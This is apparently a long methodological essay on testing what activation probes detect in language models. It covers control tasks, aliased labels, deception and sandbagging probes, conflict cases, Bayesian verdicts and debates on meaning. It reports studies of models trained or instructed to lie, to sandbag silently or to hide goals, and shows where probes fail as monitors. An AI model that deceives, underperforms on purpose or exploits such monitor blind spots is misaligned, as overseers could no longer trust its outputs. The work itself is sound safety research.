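Later papers criticised control tasks. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), they are unlike real language, where a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, because each word has only one label in a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the probed model had random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe's capacity.

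High selectivity also doesn't rule out reliance on keywords. Memorising random categories for thousands of words takes much more capacity than learning that "wrongly" is suspicious, so a probe can fail the control task and still use that shortcut. Some studies use a different control and give every example its own random label. These labels follow no rule that could carry over to new examples, so any probe should score near chance on held-out data. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a probe trained on random labels had an accuracy of 0.49, while the real probe reached 0.9975 at separating reasoning tasks from memory tasks. But TF-IDF also reached 0.96, so words alone could separate most of the examples.

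A control task is more informative if it preserves the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studied probes that predict success from a model's activations. Success rates differed between positions, so the probes could have relied on position. One control shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which kept the success rate at each position but broke the link between individual activations and their labels. The real probes' AUROC exceeded the control probes' by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so the real probes were using more than position.

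For the imagined detector, the researcher would shuffle the labels among prompts that contain "wrongly", and separately among those that don't. If every prompt with the word is positive and every prompt without it is negative, shuffling leaves the labels unchanged, so the control probe does exactly as well as the real one and the selectivity is zero. To show that the detector uses more than this keyword, the researcher needs at least one group with both labels, and could get one by adding harmless prompts such as "Never answer wrongly".

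## When the detector reads a meaning, but not the intended one

A detector can respond to the meaning of a text and still detect the wrong property. Suppose every positive prompt in the training data tells the model to answer wrongly and the model always does, while the negatives are ordinary questions that it answers correctly. Three properties are then present in every positive example and absent from every negative one: the model was told to answer wrongly, it is answering wrongly, and the conversation is about wrong answers. These properties are aliased, so a detector could learn any of them and fit the training data equally well.

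Paraphrasing or moving the training cue can't show whether a detector responds to the topic of wrong answers, the instruction to answer wrongly, or the behaviour of answering wrongly. If "Make sure your reply misses the mark" replaces the cue, or the cue moves to the end of the prompt, all three properties are still present, and a detector of any of them flags the prompt. The negation "Never deliberately answer wrongly" is more useful because it keeps the topic but removes the instruction and the wrong answer. A detector of the topic still flags it, but a detector of the instruction and a detector of the behaviour don't, so the negation can't distinguish between those two. That difference matters if the detector is supposed to catch a model that underperforms without being told to.

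### An ally, a rival and a secret bit

Jayabahu designed his game so that two properties would always vary together. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user asks for it, claiming to be either an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. In the main version, the model replies with one of two letters. The prompt changes which bit each letter stands for on every trial, so the letter alone doesn't reveal the answer.

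Let t be the true bit and a the answer that the game prescribes. Then

a = t on ally trials, and a = 1 − t on rival trials.

A researcher who trains a truth probe on ally trials alone uses t as the label. A probe for the prescribed answer would use a, but on these trials a and t are the same list of zeros and ones, so training would produce the same weights. The resulting probe could be called either a truth probe or a prescribed-answer probe.

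On rival trials, the two names make opposite predictions. Replacing t with 1 − t turns every positive into a negative and the reverse, so each correctly ranked pair becomes an incorrectly ranked one, and ties still count as half. Therefore

AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1.

For example, suppose two rival trials with a true bit of 1 score 0.2 and 0.5, and two with a true bit of 0 score 0.4 and 0.9. Only one of the four pairs (0.5 against 0.4) is in the right order for truth, so the AUROC is 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer. A truth probe with an AUROC near zero therefore detects the prescribed answer very well.

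Jayabahu compared probes trained only on ally trials with probes trained on both ally and rival trials, testing both on new rival trials. The table gives their AUROC for truth at the final layer. Some models had been trained with rewards to deceive rivals, while others had only been instructed to.

| Model | Lies to rivals | Trained on ally trials | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
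| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, same answer to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last column shows that the true bit was still in the activations. It does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels, because the mixed training set was also about twice as large, with 700 examples against about 350 in the ally set. The two labels agree on every ally trial, so adding more ally trials could not have separated them, but it might still have changed the probe. Jayabahu did not run a comparison with training sets of equal size.

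In the last two rows, training had gone wrong and the model gave every rival the same answer, which was false about half the time. The probes trained on ally trials ranked truth fairly well there, although their training labels were as ambiguous as in the other rows. Aliasing therefore doesn't determine which property a probe will pick up. The layer also matters, since several of the probes that reversed at the final layer ranked truth perfectly at earlier ones.

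Even in the first row, some other properties can't be told apart. Gemma lied on every rival trial, so the prescribed answer was always the answer it was about to give, and the ally-trained probe could be detecting either. The mixed-trained probe might only be detecting a copy of the bit from the system prompt. Direct copying is an unlikely explanation in the version of the game where the model must work out the bit from two quantities, but no reward-trained model learned to play that version.

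A similar reversal occurs with ordinary sentences. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In Llama-3.1-8B, probes at layers 4 to 10 were almost perfect on the first kind and had an AUROC near 0 on the second. An affirmative statement is true when the city and country match, but adding "not" makes truth and matching opposites, as the rival does in the game. A probe that detected matching places would produce this result. From the middle layers on, probes trained on the same data worked on both kinds, so the affirmative statements did not force the probes to learn the wrong property.

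### Two perfect probes that disagree

Researchers often train a new probe for each prompt or model they compare. If more than one property fits the training labels, each new probe may learn a different one, and the comparison then mixes changes in the model with changes in the probe.

Jayabahu tested this with 15 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals, all given to the same Llama-3.1-8B. He trained one probe on ally trials with a reference wording and froze it, then applied it to the other 14. He also trained a new probe for each of those 14 on ally trials with that wording. The AUROC for truth on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 for the new probes, but only from 0.875 to 1.000 for the frozen one.

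The largest gap came from a wording that demanded lying to every rival. The new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly. No test on ally trials could have shown which probe to trust as a detector of truth. Someone who saw only the 0.080 might have concluded that the stronger instruction made the model hide the truth. Differences in behaviour don't explain the gap, because another wording led the model to lie almost equally often (80.3% against 80.5%) and its new probe scored 0.998.

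A frozen probe tests whether an old rule still works, while a retrained one tests whether the information is still recoverable, so freezing is not always better, and Jayabahu recommends reporting both results. When he applied mixed-trained probes from the game with a stated bit to the version with an inferred bit, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes trained on the second version reached 1.000.

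### Instruction or intent

Many deception probes have a more realistic version of the same ambiguity. They are trained on pairs of instructions to the model, one to be honest and one to deceive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained one of their probes this way and tested it on Llama-3.3-70B in settings such as concealing insider trading and deliberately failing safety evaluations. The AUROCs for telling deceptive from honest responses were between 0.96 and 0.999.

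In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) used this method and examined what such probes detect. Their default prompts were "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and the same sentence with "deceptive" in place of "honest". After each prompt, they inserted the same factual statement as the model's reply and averaged the activations over all but its last five tokens. Because the statement is the same in both cases, the label doesn't depend on whether the reply is true, but the method doesn't separate the instruction to deceive from an intention to deceive.

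The researchers trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B with different prompts, facts, layers and readout positions. The choice of prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. They conclude that the probes capture deceptive intent rather than particular content. The small effect of the facts suggests that the probes don't depend on subject matter, but the large effect of the prompt is what we would expect if the probes detected the instruction itself.

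A follow-up test has the same limitation. Natarajan and colleagues wrote prompts for 16 types of deception, such as evasion and forgery, and checked whether each probe detected its own type in new scenarios. For 8 of the 16 types, the matching probe ranked among the top three. But the new scenarios also included differently worded instructions on whether the model should engage in the deception, so a probe that detected only instructions could have passed.

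Jayabahu argues that the training label only records which instruction was present. He repeated the construction in his game with inserted replies that did not mention the bit, so none was false, yet the probes still separated the instructions. In the test with held-out wordings, a probe for the deceptive instruction did not consistently rank cases by whether the model had obeyed it.

In one example that Natarajan and colleagues examined, the prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company, even by omitting or downplaying information. When asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, the model told the truth. The default probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained with prompts about outright lies did not. The default probe's result fits the instruction rather than the model's behaviour, although a single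 example could have other explanations. On the whole dataset of such role conflicts, the default probe had an AUROC of 0.374.

But a detector of explicit instructions should fail when there are none, and these probes often still work. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested Llama-3.1-70B in two kinds of scenario. In instructed scenarios, the system prompt told the model to be honest or to deceive, and that instruction determined the label. In spontaneous scenarios, the model had only an incentive to deceive, and GPT-4.1 Mini judged whether each response was deceptive. Both honest and deceptive responses came from scenarios with an incentive, so a probe could not distinguish them by detecting the incentive alone.

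| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed, responses | Instructed, responses | 1.000 |
| Instructed, end of prompt | Spontaneous, responses | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous, responses | Instructed, responses | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous, responses | Spontaneous, responses | 0.981 |
| Spontaneous, end of prompt | Spontaneous, end of prompt | 0.604 |

The probe trained on instructed deception reached 0.918 where the model had received no instructions, so it had learned more than the presence of an instruction. That figure is somewhat optimistic because it comes from the best combination of readout positions for that transfer. The probe trained on spontaneous deception scored even higher when tested on instructed deception. Still, both probes may be detecting a misleading answer rather than an intent to mislead. Before the model responded, a probe barely predicted spontaneous deception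 (0.604). After the response, a probe could detect that the answer contradicts or leaves out a fact given in the prompt.

A third possibility is that the detector responds to the topic, since honest talk about deception can set off the probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained. Their false-alarm rate of 1% on unrelated chat doesn't measure this problem. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on misaligned models, tested their probes on harder non-deceptive examples. In some, the model gave false answers openly, as sarcasm or in a game of "wrong answers only". In others, it recited a deceptive line as an actor or translated one. The probes often raised false alarms. The sarcasm and game examples contain falsehoods without intent to deceive, and the translations contain deceptive text without a deceptive speaker. A probe that responds to all of these may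 have learned a meaning shared by many deceptive situations, but that meaning isn't deception itself.

### When no text gives the behaviour away

In many tests, the model's prompt or written reasoning describes what the model is doing. The system prompt may contain an instruction to underperform, or the reasoning may contain a plan to do so. These tests can't show whether a detector has found the behaviour or only the description, which a text classifier could find without access to activations.

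*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* measures how much probes depend on such descriptions when detecting sandbagging, bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). When the researchers filtered out the tokens that gave the behaviour away, the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, the AUROC was 0.58 for bias (compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation) and 0.51 for sandbagging (compared with 0.89).

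An AUROC of 0.51 means that the sandbagging probe was useless on a model that underperformed silently, but the model's activations may still contain signs of sandbagging. Training may have changed how the model represents the behaviour, in which case a different probe could succeed. The filtering result is also ambiguous, because a model may decide to underperform while it writes its reasoning. Filtering out tokens from that reasoning can therefore remove activations that reflect the decision along with the words that describe it.

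*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports better results on models that lie without saying so. It used eight models trained to have a hidden goal or behaviour, with a separate probe for each. The probes compared false denials of the model's own goal with honest denials of goals it did not have. The researchers removed the written reasoning and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" at the end. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models. The one clear failure was a model that sandbagged on maths, with an AUROC of 0.63.

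Honest denials are good matched negatives for false ones, since both deny having a goal. But every false denial concerns the goal the model was trained on, so a probe could also detect that the goal is familiar. On prompts for an enterprise tier, one probe caught 94% of the model's false denials with 2% false alarms. At the same threshold, it flagged only 2% of denials of the same goal on the free tier, where the model apparently did not pursue it. Familiarity alone would not produce this difference, but the AUROC on the free tier was still 0.75, so familiarity may have contributed to the scores. The added question complicates this further, because it may cause the model to assess its own honesty when it otherwise wouldn't.

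Neither study shows whether probes in general need textual evidence. Both found sandbagging especially hard to detect, which is a reason for caution about the imagined detector, because its training prompts all state the instruction openly.

### Finding cases where the candidates disagree

To find out which property a detector has learned, the researcher lists the candidate properties and collects cases where they would give different labels. Devbunova did this for evaluation awareness by crossing format with purpose. The table gives such cases for the three properties of the imagined detector.

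| Case | Told to answer wrongly | Answers wrongly | Concerns wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to answer wrongly, and obeys (training) | yes | yes | yes |
| Ordinary question, correct answer (training) | no | no | no |
| Told to answer wrongly, but answers correctly | yes | no | yes |
| Ordinary question, honest mistake | no | yes | no |
| Correct answer about why pupils make mistakes | no | no | yes |

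The first two rows can't separate any of the columns, however many examples they contain. The disobedience row separates the instruction from the behaviour, and the row with the question about pupils separates the instruction from the topic. Adding another candidate, such as an intention to mislead the user, would require more rows. One could be a game of "wrong answers only", where all three properties in the table are present but the user isn't misled.

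Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, applied this approach to probes meant to detect correct answers. Models usually judge their own answers accurately, so a probe trained on correctness may have learned the model's judgement instead. Lu had four models answer maths questions and questions about film actors, then asked each model separately whether its answer was correct. He kept only answers that the model judged correct or wrong with fairly high confidence. The decisive cases were correct answers that the model judged wrong and wrong answers that it judged correct, such as 14 × 14 = 197.

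Lu took the average difference in activations between correct and wrong answers in one subject and used it as a probe in the other. The activations came from the end of the answer, before the model was asked to judge it. In all eight combinations of model and direction of transfer, the probe ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874. Because correctness and endorsement are opposites in these cases, the AUROC for correctness was only 0.126 to 0.433. A probe can therefore carry over to an unfamiliar subject and still follow the model's opinion when that opinion is wrong. Lu notes that his selected cases don't show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use, and that he tested only simple linear directions. A probe trained on conflict cases might find information about correctness that the average difference misses.

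Whether enough conflict cases exist depends on the model's behaviour. For instruction pairs, Jayabahu calculates how often the instruction and the lie have the same label:

agreement = ½ × [(1 − h) + d]

Here h is the rate at which the model lies when told to be honest, and d is the rate at which it lies when told to lie. The formula assumes that the two instructions appear equally often and that the deceptive instruction always asks for a false answer. With five wordings of the instructions, Gemma-2-9B had h = 0.121 and d = 0.850, so the two labels agreed in 86.5% of cases. If the model always obeys, the labels always agree, and no test on those cases can distinguish a lie detector from an instruction detector.

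This test therefore needs many trials when the model almost always follows instructions. To get at least 25 cases in which the model was told to answer wrongly but answered correctly, a researcher needs about 25/0.05 = 500 trials if the model obeys 95% of the time, and 2,500 if it obeys 99% of the time. Qwen2.5-14B lied on all 1,490 trials in which Jayabahu told it to, so he had no such cases. The only conflicts between instruction and behaviour came from the 2.9% of trials in which it lied despite an instruction to be honest. Honest mistakes and spontaneous deception can supply more cases in which the behaviour occurs without the instruction.

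Testing an existing detector on conflict cases shows which property it follows, provided the researcher calculates a separate AUROC for each candidate property. Training a detector on conflict cases can prevent it from learning the wrong property, as the rival trials did in the game, but the researcher then needs new conflict cases for testing. Training on them also requires labelled examples of the behaviour itself, which may not exist for a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving.

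## Reaching a verdict from the pattern of results

Each kind of test rules out some explanations of what a detector has learned but not others, so the table combines the tests. "Pass" means a detector following a given rule would give the same verdicts as one that had learned the intended meaning. In the column for harmless instructions, the negatives are commands such as "Answer in plain English". In the conflict cases, the instruction, the behaviour and the topic have different labels.

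| What the rule responds to | New phrasing family | No shared vocabulary | Cue at the end | Harmless instructions | Same-word pairs | Conflict cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact keywords | depends on the words | fail | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Soft keywords or topic | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Format | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | may pass |
| A fixed position | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail | may pass |
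| An unordered collection of concepts | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | may pass |
| A different meaning with the same labels | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| The intended meaning | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Same-word pairs exclude five of the six rival explanations, more than any other test. They aren't enough on their own, because a narrow rule can also pass them. For example, a detector that flags "answer wrongly" unless "never" comes directly before it will get many negation pairs right, but it will fail the tests with new wordings because it misses every paraphrase.

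*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available tests cannot tell apart. It gives the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. A detector that has passed only the first three tests in the table could still be following any of five rules, including the intended one, and more tests of those three kinds would not show which.

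### A Bayesian calculation

The table treats every result as certain, but a keyword detector may pass a test by luck and a good detector may fail one. Bayes' rule accounts for this. It multiplies the prior probability of each explanation by the probability of the observed results under that explanation, then rescales the products to sum to 1.

Suppose a detector has learned exact keywords, the topic or the intended meaning, and each possibility has a prior probability of one third. The table gives invented probabilities of passing four tests.

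| Explanation | New phrasing family | No shared vocabulary | Cue at the end | Same-word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Topic | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Meaning | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

For keywords, the probability of passing the first three tests is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.024. The probabilities for topic and meaning are 0.729 and about 0.770. Dividing all three by their sum gives the second row of the next table.

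| Results | Keywords | Topic | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests yet | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| First three passed | 2% | 48% | 51% |
| All four passed | 0.2% | 10% | 90% |
| First three passed, same-word pairs failed | 3% | 87% | 10% |
| Only same-word pairs tested, and passed | 5% | 10% | 86% |

Passing three of the four tests nearly rules out a keyword detector but barely separates a topic detector from a meaning detector. Both are equally likely to recognise paraphrases that share no words and cues at the end, so those two results don't change the odds between them. Passing the same-word pairs multiplies the odds in favour of meaning by 0.9/0.1 = 9. In this example, that one test does far more to separate meaning from topic than the other three together.

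The calculation also assumes that the results are independent once we know what the detector has learned. If the detector passes a second set of same-word pairs, multiplying by 0.9 and 0.1 again would raise the probability that it has learned meaning to 99%. But a topic detector that passed the first set because it had learned to subtract points for "never" would probably pass a second set of negations for the same reason, so the second pass may add almost no evidence. A set of quotations would be more informative.

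More importantly, the calculation leaves out aliased meanings, which are different meanings with the same labels. If we add one as a fourth explanation, with an equal prior and the same pass probabilities as the intended meaning, each of the two has a 47% probability after four passes. Further tests on which the two meanings agree cannot distinguish them, just as ally trials could not distinguish two of Jayabahu's probes.

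### An invented evaluation from data to verdict

The following evaluation, like the detector it tests, is invented. The evaluators train a probe on 12 phrasing families, with harmless instructions among the negatives. They choose the layer and threshold using only these families, then freeze the probe. They also train a classifier on averaged static embeddings of the same prompts.

The test data consist of 16 new families, each with 100 positive and 100 negative prompts. Eight families share some words with the training cues, and eight share no content words. The evaluators also use the second eight to build same-word pairs and prompts with the cue moved to the end. The negative text forbids a wrong answer in half of the pairs and quotes the instruction in the other half.

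| Test | Probe AUROC (95% interval) | Lowest family | Instructions caught at 5% false alarms | Static embeddings AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New families, some shared words | 0.97 (0.95–0.99) | 0.94 | 85% | 0.93 |
| New families, no shared words | 0.93 (0.86–1.00) | 0.74 | 72% | 0.81 |
| The same, with the cue at the end | 0.92 (0.85–0.99) | 0.71 | 69% | 0.81 |
| Same words, negated | 0.88 (0.83–0.93) | 0.74 | 53% | 0.50 |
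| Same words, quoted | 0.60 (0.53–0.67) | 0.47 | 11% | 0.50 |

The intervals treat the AUROC of each family as one observation. With eight families, the interval is

mean ± 2.36 × s / √8

where s is the standard deviation of the eight scores and 2.36 comes from Student's t distribution with seven degrees of freedom. In the second row, s is 0.079, which gives 0.93 ± 0.07. The interval leaves out wordings unlike those in the eight families.

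In the last column, the unchanged 0.81 and the two scores of 0.50 are inevitable for a classifier that ignores word order, so the informative comparisons are in the second and fourth rows. The probe beats the static embeddings by 0.12 when the wording is new, and it usually ranks an instruction above its negation.

The probe clearly handles quotations poorly. At the threshold chosen in training, it flags 80% of the instructions in this test but also 69% of the quotations. Pooling negations and quotations into one test would have hidden this weakness.

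The lowest family in the second and third rows uses the idiom "Make a hash of your reply". Human readers agree that it asks for a bad answer. The language model, however, answers wrongly after only 40% of these prompts, compared with at least 90% in the other families, and sometimes it computes a cryptographic hash. The evaluators keep the family in the results and report this explanation beside it. Their verdict reads:

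> The probe detects instructions to answer wrongly in new wordings, including some that share no content words with its training cues (AUROC 0.93, 95% interval 0.86–1.00 over eight families). Exact keywords cannot explain this, and averaged word embeddings explain only part of it. The probe usually separates an instruction from its negation but often flags a quoted instruction. We did not test whether it responds to the instruction or to the wrong answer that usually follows.

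### Wording weak, moderate and strong claims

Joshi and colleagues list which claims each kind of evidence supports and which it doesn't. For example, if a layer's activations predict whether a model will refuse a request, researchers may write that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. The table does the same for claims about the imagined detector.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Model wording |
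|---|---|---|
| Weak | Held-out phrasing families | "The probe separates instructions to answer wrongly from ordinary questions in eight wordings absent from training." |
| Moderate | The above, disjoint vocabulary, same-word pairs and a static-embedding baseline | "In the constructions tested, the probe responds to whether the text gives the instruction, and not only to its words or topic." |
| Strong | All of the above and conflict cases, on new families | "The probe follows the instruction even where the topic or the model's behaviour points the other way, in every construction tested." |

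The invented evaluation supports the moderate wording for negation but not for quotation. Even the strong claim is only about the detector. For claims about what the model uses, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends using probes to generate hypotheses and causal methods to test them. It also recommends repeating probing studies with different random seeds and data splits.

Some published claims would need only a small change. The claim about style in *The Confidence Manifold* could become "The separation persists when a stock opening precedes the answer." Tsatsos's claim already includes its main limitation, since he writes that how much his probes detect beyond textual cues depends on the test set.

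### Explaining a failed test

Evaluators can't conclude from a failed transfer that a detector has learned keywords until they rule out other causes. The easiest to check is a shifted threshold. Suppose the imagined probe, at its training threshold, catches 45% of the instructions with no shared words. In the table, it catches 72% with the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms on the new data, so much of the loss comes from the threshold. A probe used at its training threshold would still miss 55% of these instructions, but recalibration could recover many of them.

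If the AUROC also falls, the paraphrase may have changed the meaning, or averaging may have diluted the cue in a long prompt. Scoring short windows of the same text would show whether dilution is the cause. The language model may also have misread the instruction, as with "Make a hash of your reply". Checking whether the model obeys helps detect a misreading, although a model can understand an instruction and still refuse it.

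A drop in score can also reflect several changes made at once. *The Confidence Manifold* reports a drop from 0.998 to 0.926, but the first figure comes from answers the probe was trained on and the second from paraphrased answers to unseen questions. The new questions may account for some or all of the difference. Scoring the probe on the original answers to those unseen questions would separate the effect of the new questions from the effect of paraphrasing.

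Retraining can also help explain a failed transfer. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained new probes on the target data for three deception tests, limiting the probes to 100 directions in the activations.

| Test | Transferred probe | Probe trained on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, confirmation | 0.874 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.950 |
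| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The paper concludes that the information was present and that the original probe had learned a direction that didn't generalise. This is a reasonable explanation for the gap. However, a probe trained on sandbagging data can also learn shortcuts specific to that data, so its score of 0.869 needs to be checked with the same baselines and matched negatives as any other successful result.

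### Whether text alone can yield meaning

The evaluation above assumes that a text has a meaning and that a detector could respond to it. Some researchers deny that a system trained only on text can learn meaning. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers use those expressions to achieve, and defines understanding as recovering the intent behind an expression.

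Bender and Koller's main example is an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands. It learns to predict one islander's messages so well that it can impersonate him in small talk. Then the other islander, chased by a bear, asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help because it has never connected the words to any objects. Bender and Koller conclude that no amount of text would supply that connection.

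Their argument applies to systems trained only to predict text. They explicitly exclude systems trained on data with labelled semantic relations, because such labels contain information beyond form. A label that marks a prompt as an instruction to answer wrongly arguably contains such information too, so their argument doesn't rule out a detector that learns some aspect of meaning. But they warn that labelled datasets often contain artefacts that a system can exploit instead of learning meaning. They also call semantic similarity a weak reflection of meaning, which would be a fair description of soft keywords.

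*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that Bender and Koller's definition of meaning is demanding. Under it, a translation system that consults a rich internal model of the world still works without meaning if it built that model from language alone. The result of a same-word test is therefore not evidence for or against their thesis. The paper criticises researchers who cite the thesis to motivate a new training technique even though a model trained with that technique still learns only from form.

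*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) argues that meaning depends on a concept's role among other concepts, not on reference to objects. People understand "justice", which refers to no object. They would also recognise a postage stamp made of glass or one that existed only online, because a stamp is something one pays for and attaches to a letter so that someone will deliver it. On this view, whether a model has such concepts depends on how its internal states relate to each other, which can't be determined from its training data and architecture.

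Tests with swapped roles and same-word pairs are relevant to this view because they check whether a verdict depends on relations between words. But they cover only a small part of a concept's role. A detector may distinguish "answer wrongly" from "never answer wrongly" without any sign that the model connects wrong answers with beliefs, evidence or blame.

A different reply accepts that words need reference but denies that each speaker must establish it by experience. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants whose tracks happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A student named Luke texts the same sentence. He has read one line about Peano, and it was false, since Gödel proved the theorem. Unlike the ants' tracks, Luke's message still makes a false statement about Peano, because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes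 back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model may belong to such a community too, but they don't claim to have proved it. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly argues that the text in training data is meaningful because people wrote it about the world.

No test of a detector can answer this question. The ants' sentence and Luke's are identical, so any detector that reads only the text must give them the same score.

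*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) reports a proof by Merrill and colleagues that a learner with access to an oracle for assertions can emulate meaning in "strongly transparent" languages, where an expression's value never depends on its context. The paper itself found that language models can do this in practice. English isn't strongly transparent. Quotation is one of the clearest cases where value depends on context, which may be part of why it makes a hard test.

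Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, derive a limit for any representation of a text, however much training produced it. With M for the speaker's intended meaning, U for the utterance and C for its context, they split the uncertainty that remains after reading the utterance into two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first part is the uncertainty that remains even when the listener knows the context, and the second is the uncertainty that only the context can resolve. Suppose that people who write "Answer wrongly" are serious 70% of the time and joking otherwise, and that the context always makes clear which. The first part is then zero and the second is about 0.88 bits. A detector that sees only these two words can be right at most 70% of the time, whatever it has learned. Including the earlier conversation may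 raise that limit. The labels therefore need to be recoverable from the text the detector receives. This was doubtful for the opening lines of dialogue that Devbunova labelled as evaluation.

Researchers in natural language processing disagree about whether a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half agreed that it could.

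### Harding's conditions for a representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, avoids the question of how symbols acquire meaning and asks when a model's activations represent a property of its input. She proposes three conditions:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
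- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property for a particular input.

A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the label. The amount of information that the activations h carry about a property Z is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), and the probe's expected cross-entropy loss can't be lower than H(Z | h). If half of the prompts are positive, H(Z) is 1 bit, so an expected loss of 0.2 bits means the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the label. They carry just as much information about any aliased property, since it has the same labels. Same-word pairs and conflict cases help show which property the information is about.

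To test whether a model uses information about a property, a researcher makes its activations less informative about that property, keeps other information roughly unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Harding gives the example of a model choosing the verb after "the man with the children". If the model uses information about singular and plural, removing that information should move it from near certainty about "is" towards equal probabilities for "is" and "are". A switch to "was" would suggest that the intervention had disturbed something else.

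*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) gives examples of information that models hold but don't clearly use. It tested the effect of removing directions that predict when a model gives in and changes its answer. In one model, the direction scored 0.632, clearly above its chance distribution, but removing it had no effect on behaviour. Removing a direction that scored 0.710 in a second model also had no effect. In the third model, the direction scored 0.778, and removing it reduced the share of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. However, Jiang's experiments showed that a model may hold a second copy of the information, so the two null results don't prove that the models never use it.

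To test for misrepresentation, the researcher corrects the activations and checks whether the output improves. Harding's example is a model that rejects the grammatical sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activations to represent a noun should make the model accept the sentence. The equivalent case for the imagined detector is a model that answers wrongly after "Never deliberately answer wrongly". If shifting its activations towards "no instruction to answer wrongly" restores the right answer, the model had probably misrepresented the prompt. A mistake by the probe alone would not show this, because the model may not have made the same mistake.

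Philosophers disagree about whether the last condition is necessary. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects it as a criterion, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers it redundant for its purposes. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that on Dretske's account, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. On that account, representation can't simply be information, because representations can be false.

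Tests that change only the prompt give direct evidence about Harding's first condition. One method goes further and copies the model's activations on one prompt into its processing of a second prompt that differs in a single property. Harding objects that this assumes the model represented the first prompt correctly, which the prompt can't guarantee. She also accepts that if two properties are correlated in the training data and no intervention can change one without the other, it may be indeterminate which one the model represents.

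### Whether enough soft keywords would amount to understanding

Adding more soft keywords would not make a keyword detector understand instructions. A detector that adds up a separate amount for each word gives both texts in a same-word pair the same score, however long its list is.

Unlike a keyword list, a list of whole phrases could pass even the same-word pairs. Suppose every prompt has six slots with ten possible words in each, which makes a million prompts. A list with the right verdict for each one would pass every test drawn from that set, so its behaviour on those prompts would not distinguish it from a system that had learned how the words combine. Such a system would need only the 60 words and some rules. If an eleventh word were added to one slot, creating 100,000 new prompts, the system would need one new entry and the list would need 100,000.

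Evaluators can test this difference by training a detector on 1,000 of the million prompts and testing it on a random sample of the rest. If it succeeds, it can't be relying on a list of the training prompts. A linear probe on activations with 4,096 dimensions could not store the full list, since it can fit arbitrary labels to at most 4,097 prompts. If such a probe succeeds across the whole set, the language model's activations must already represent the prompts in a way that lets a simple rule separate them.

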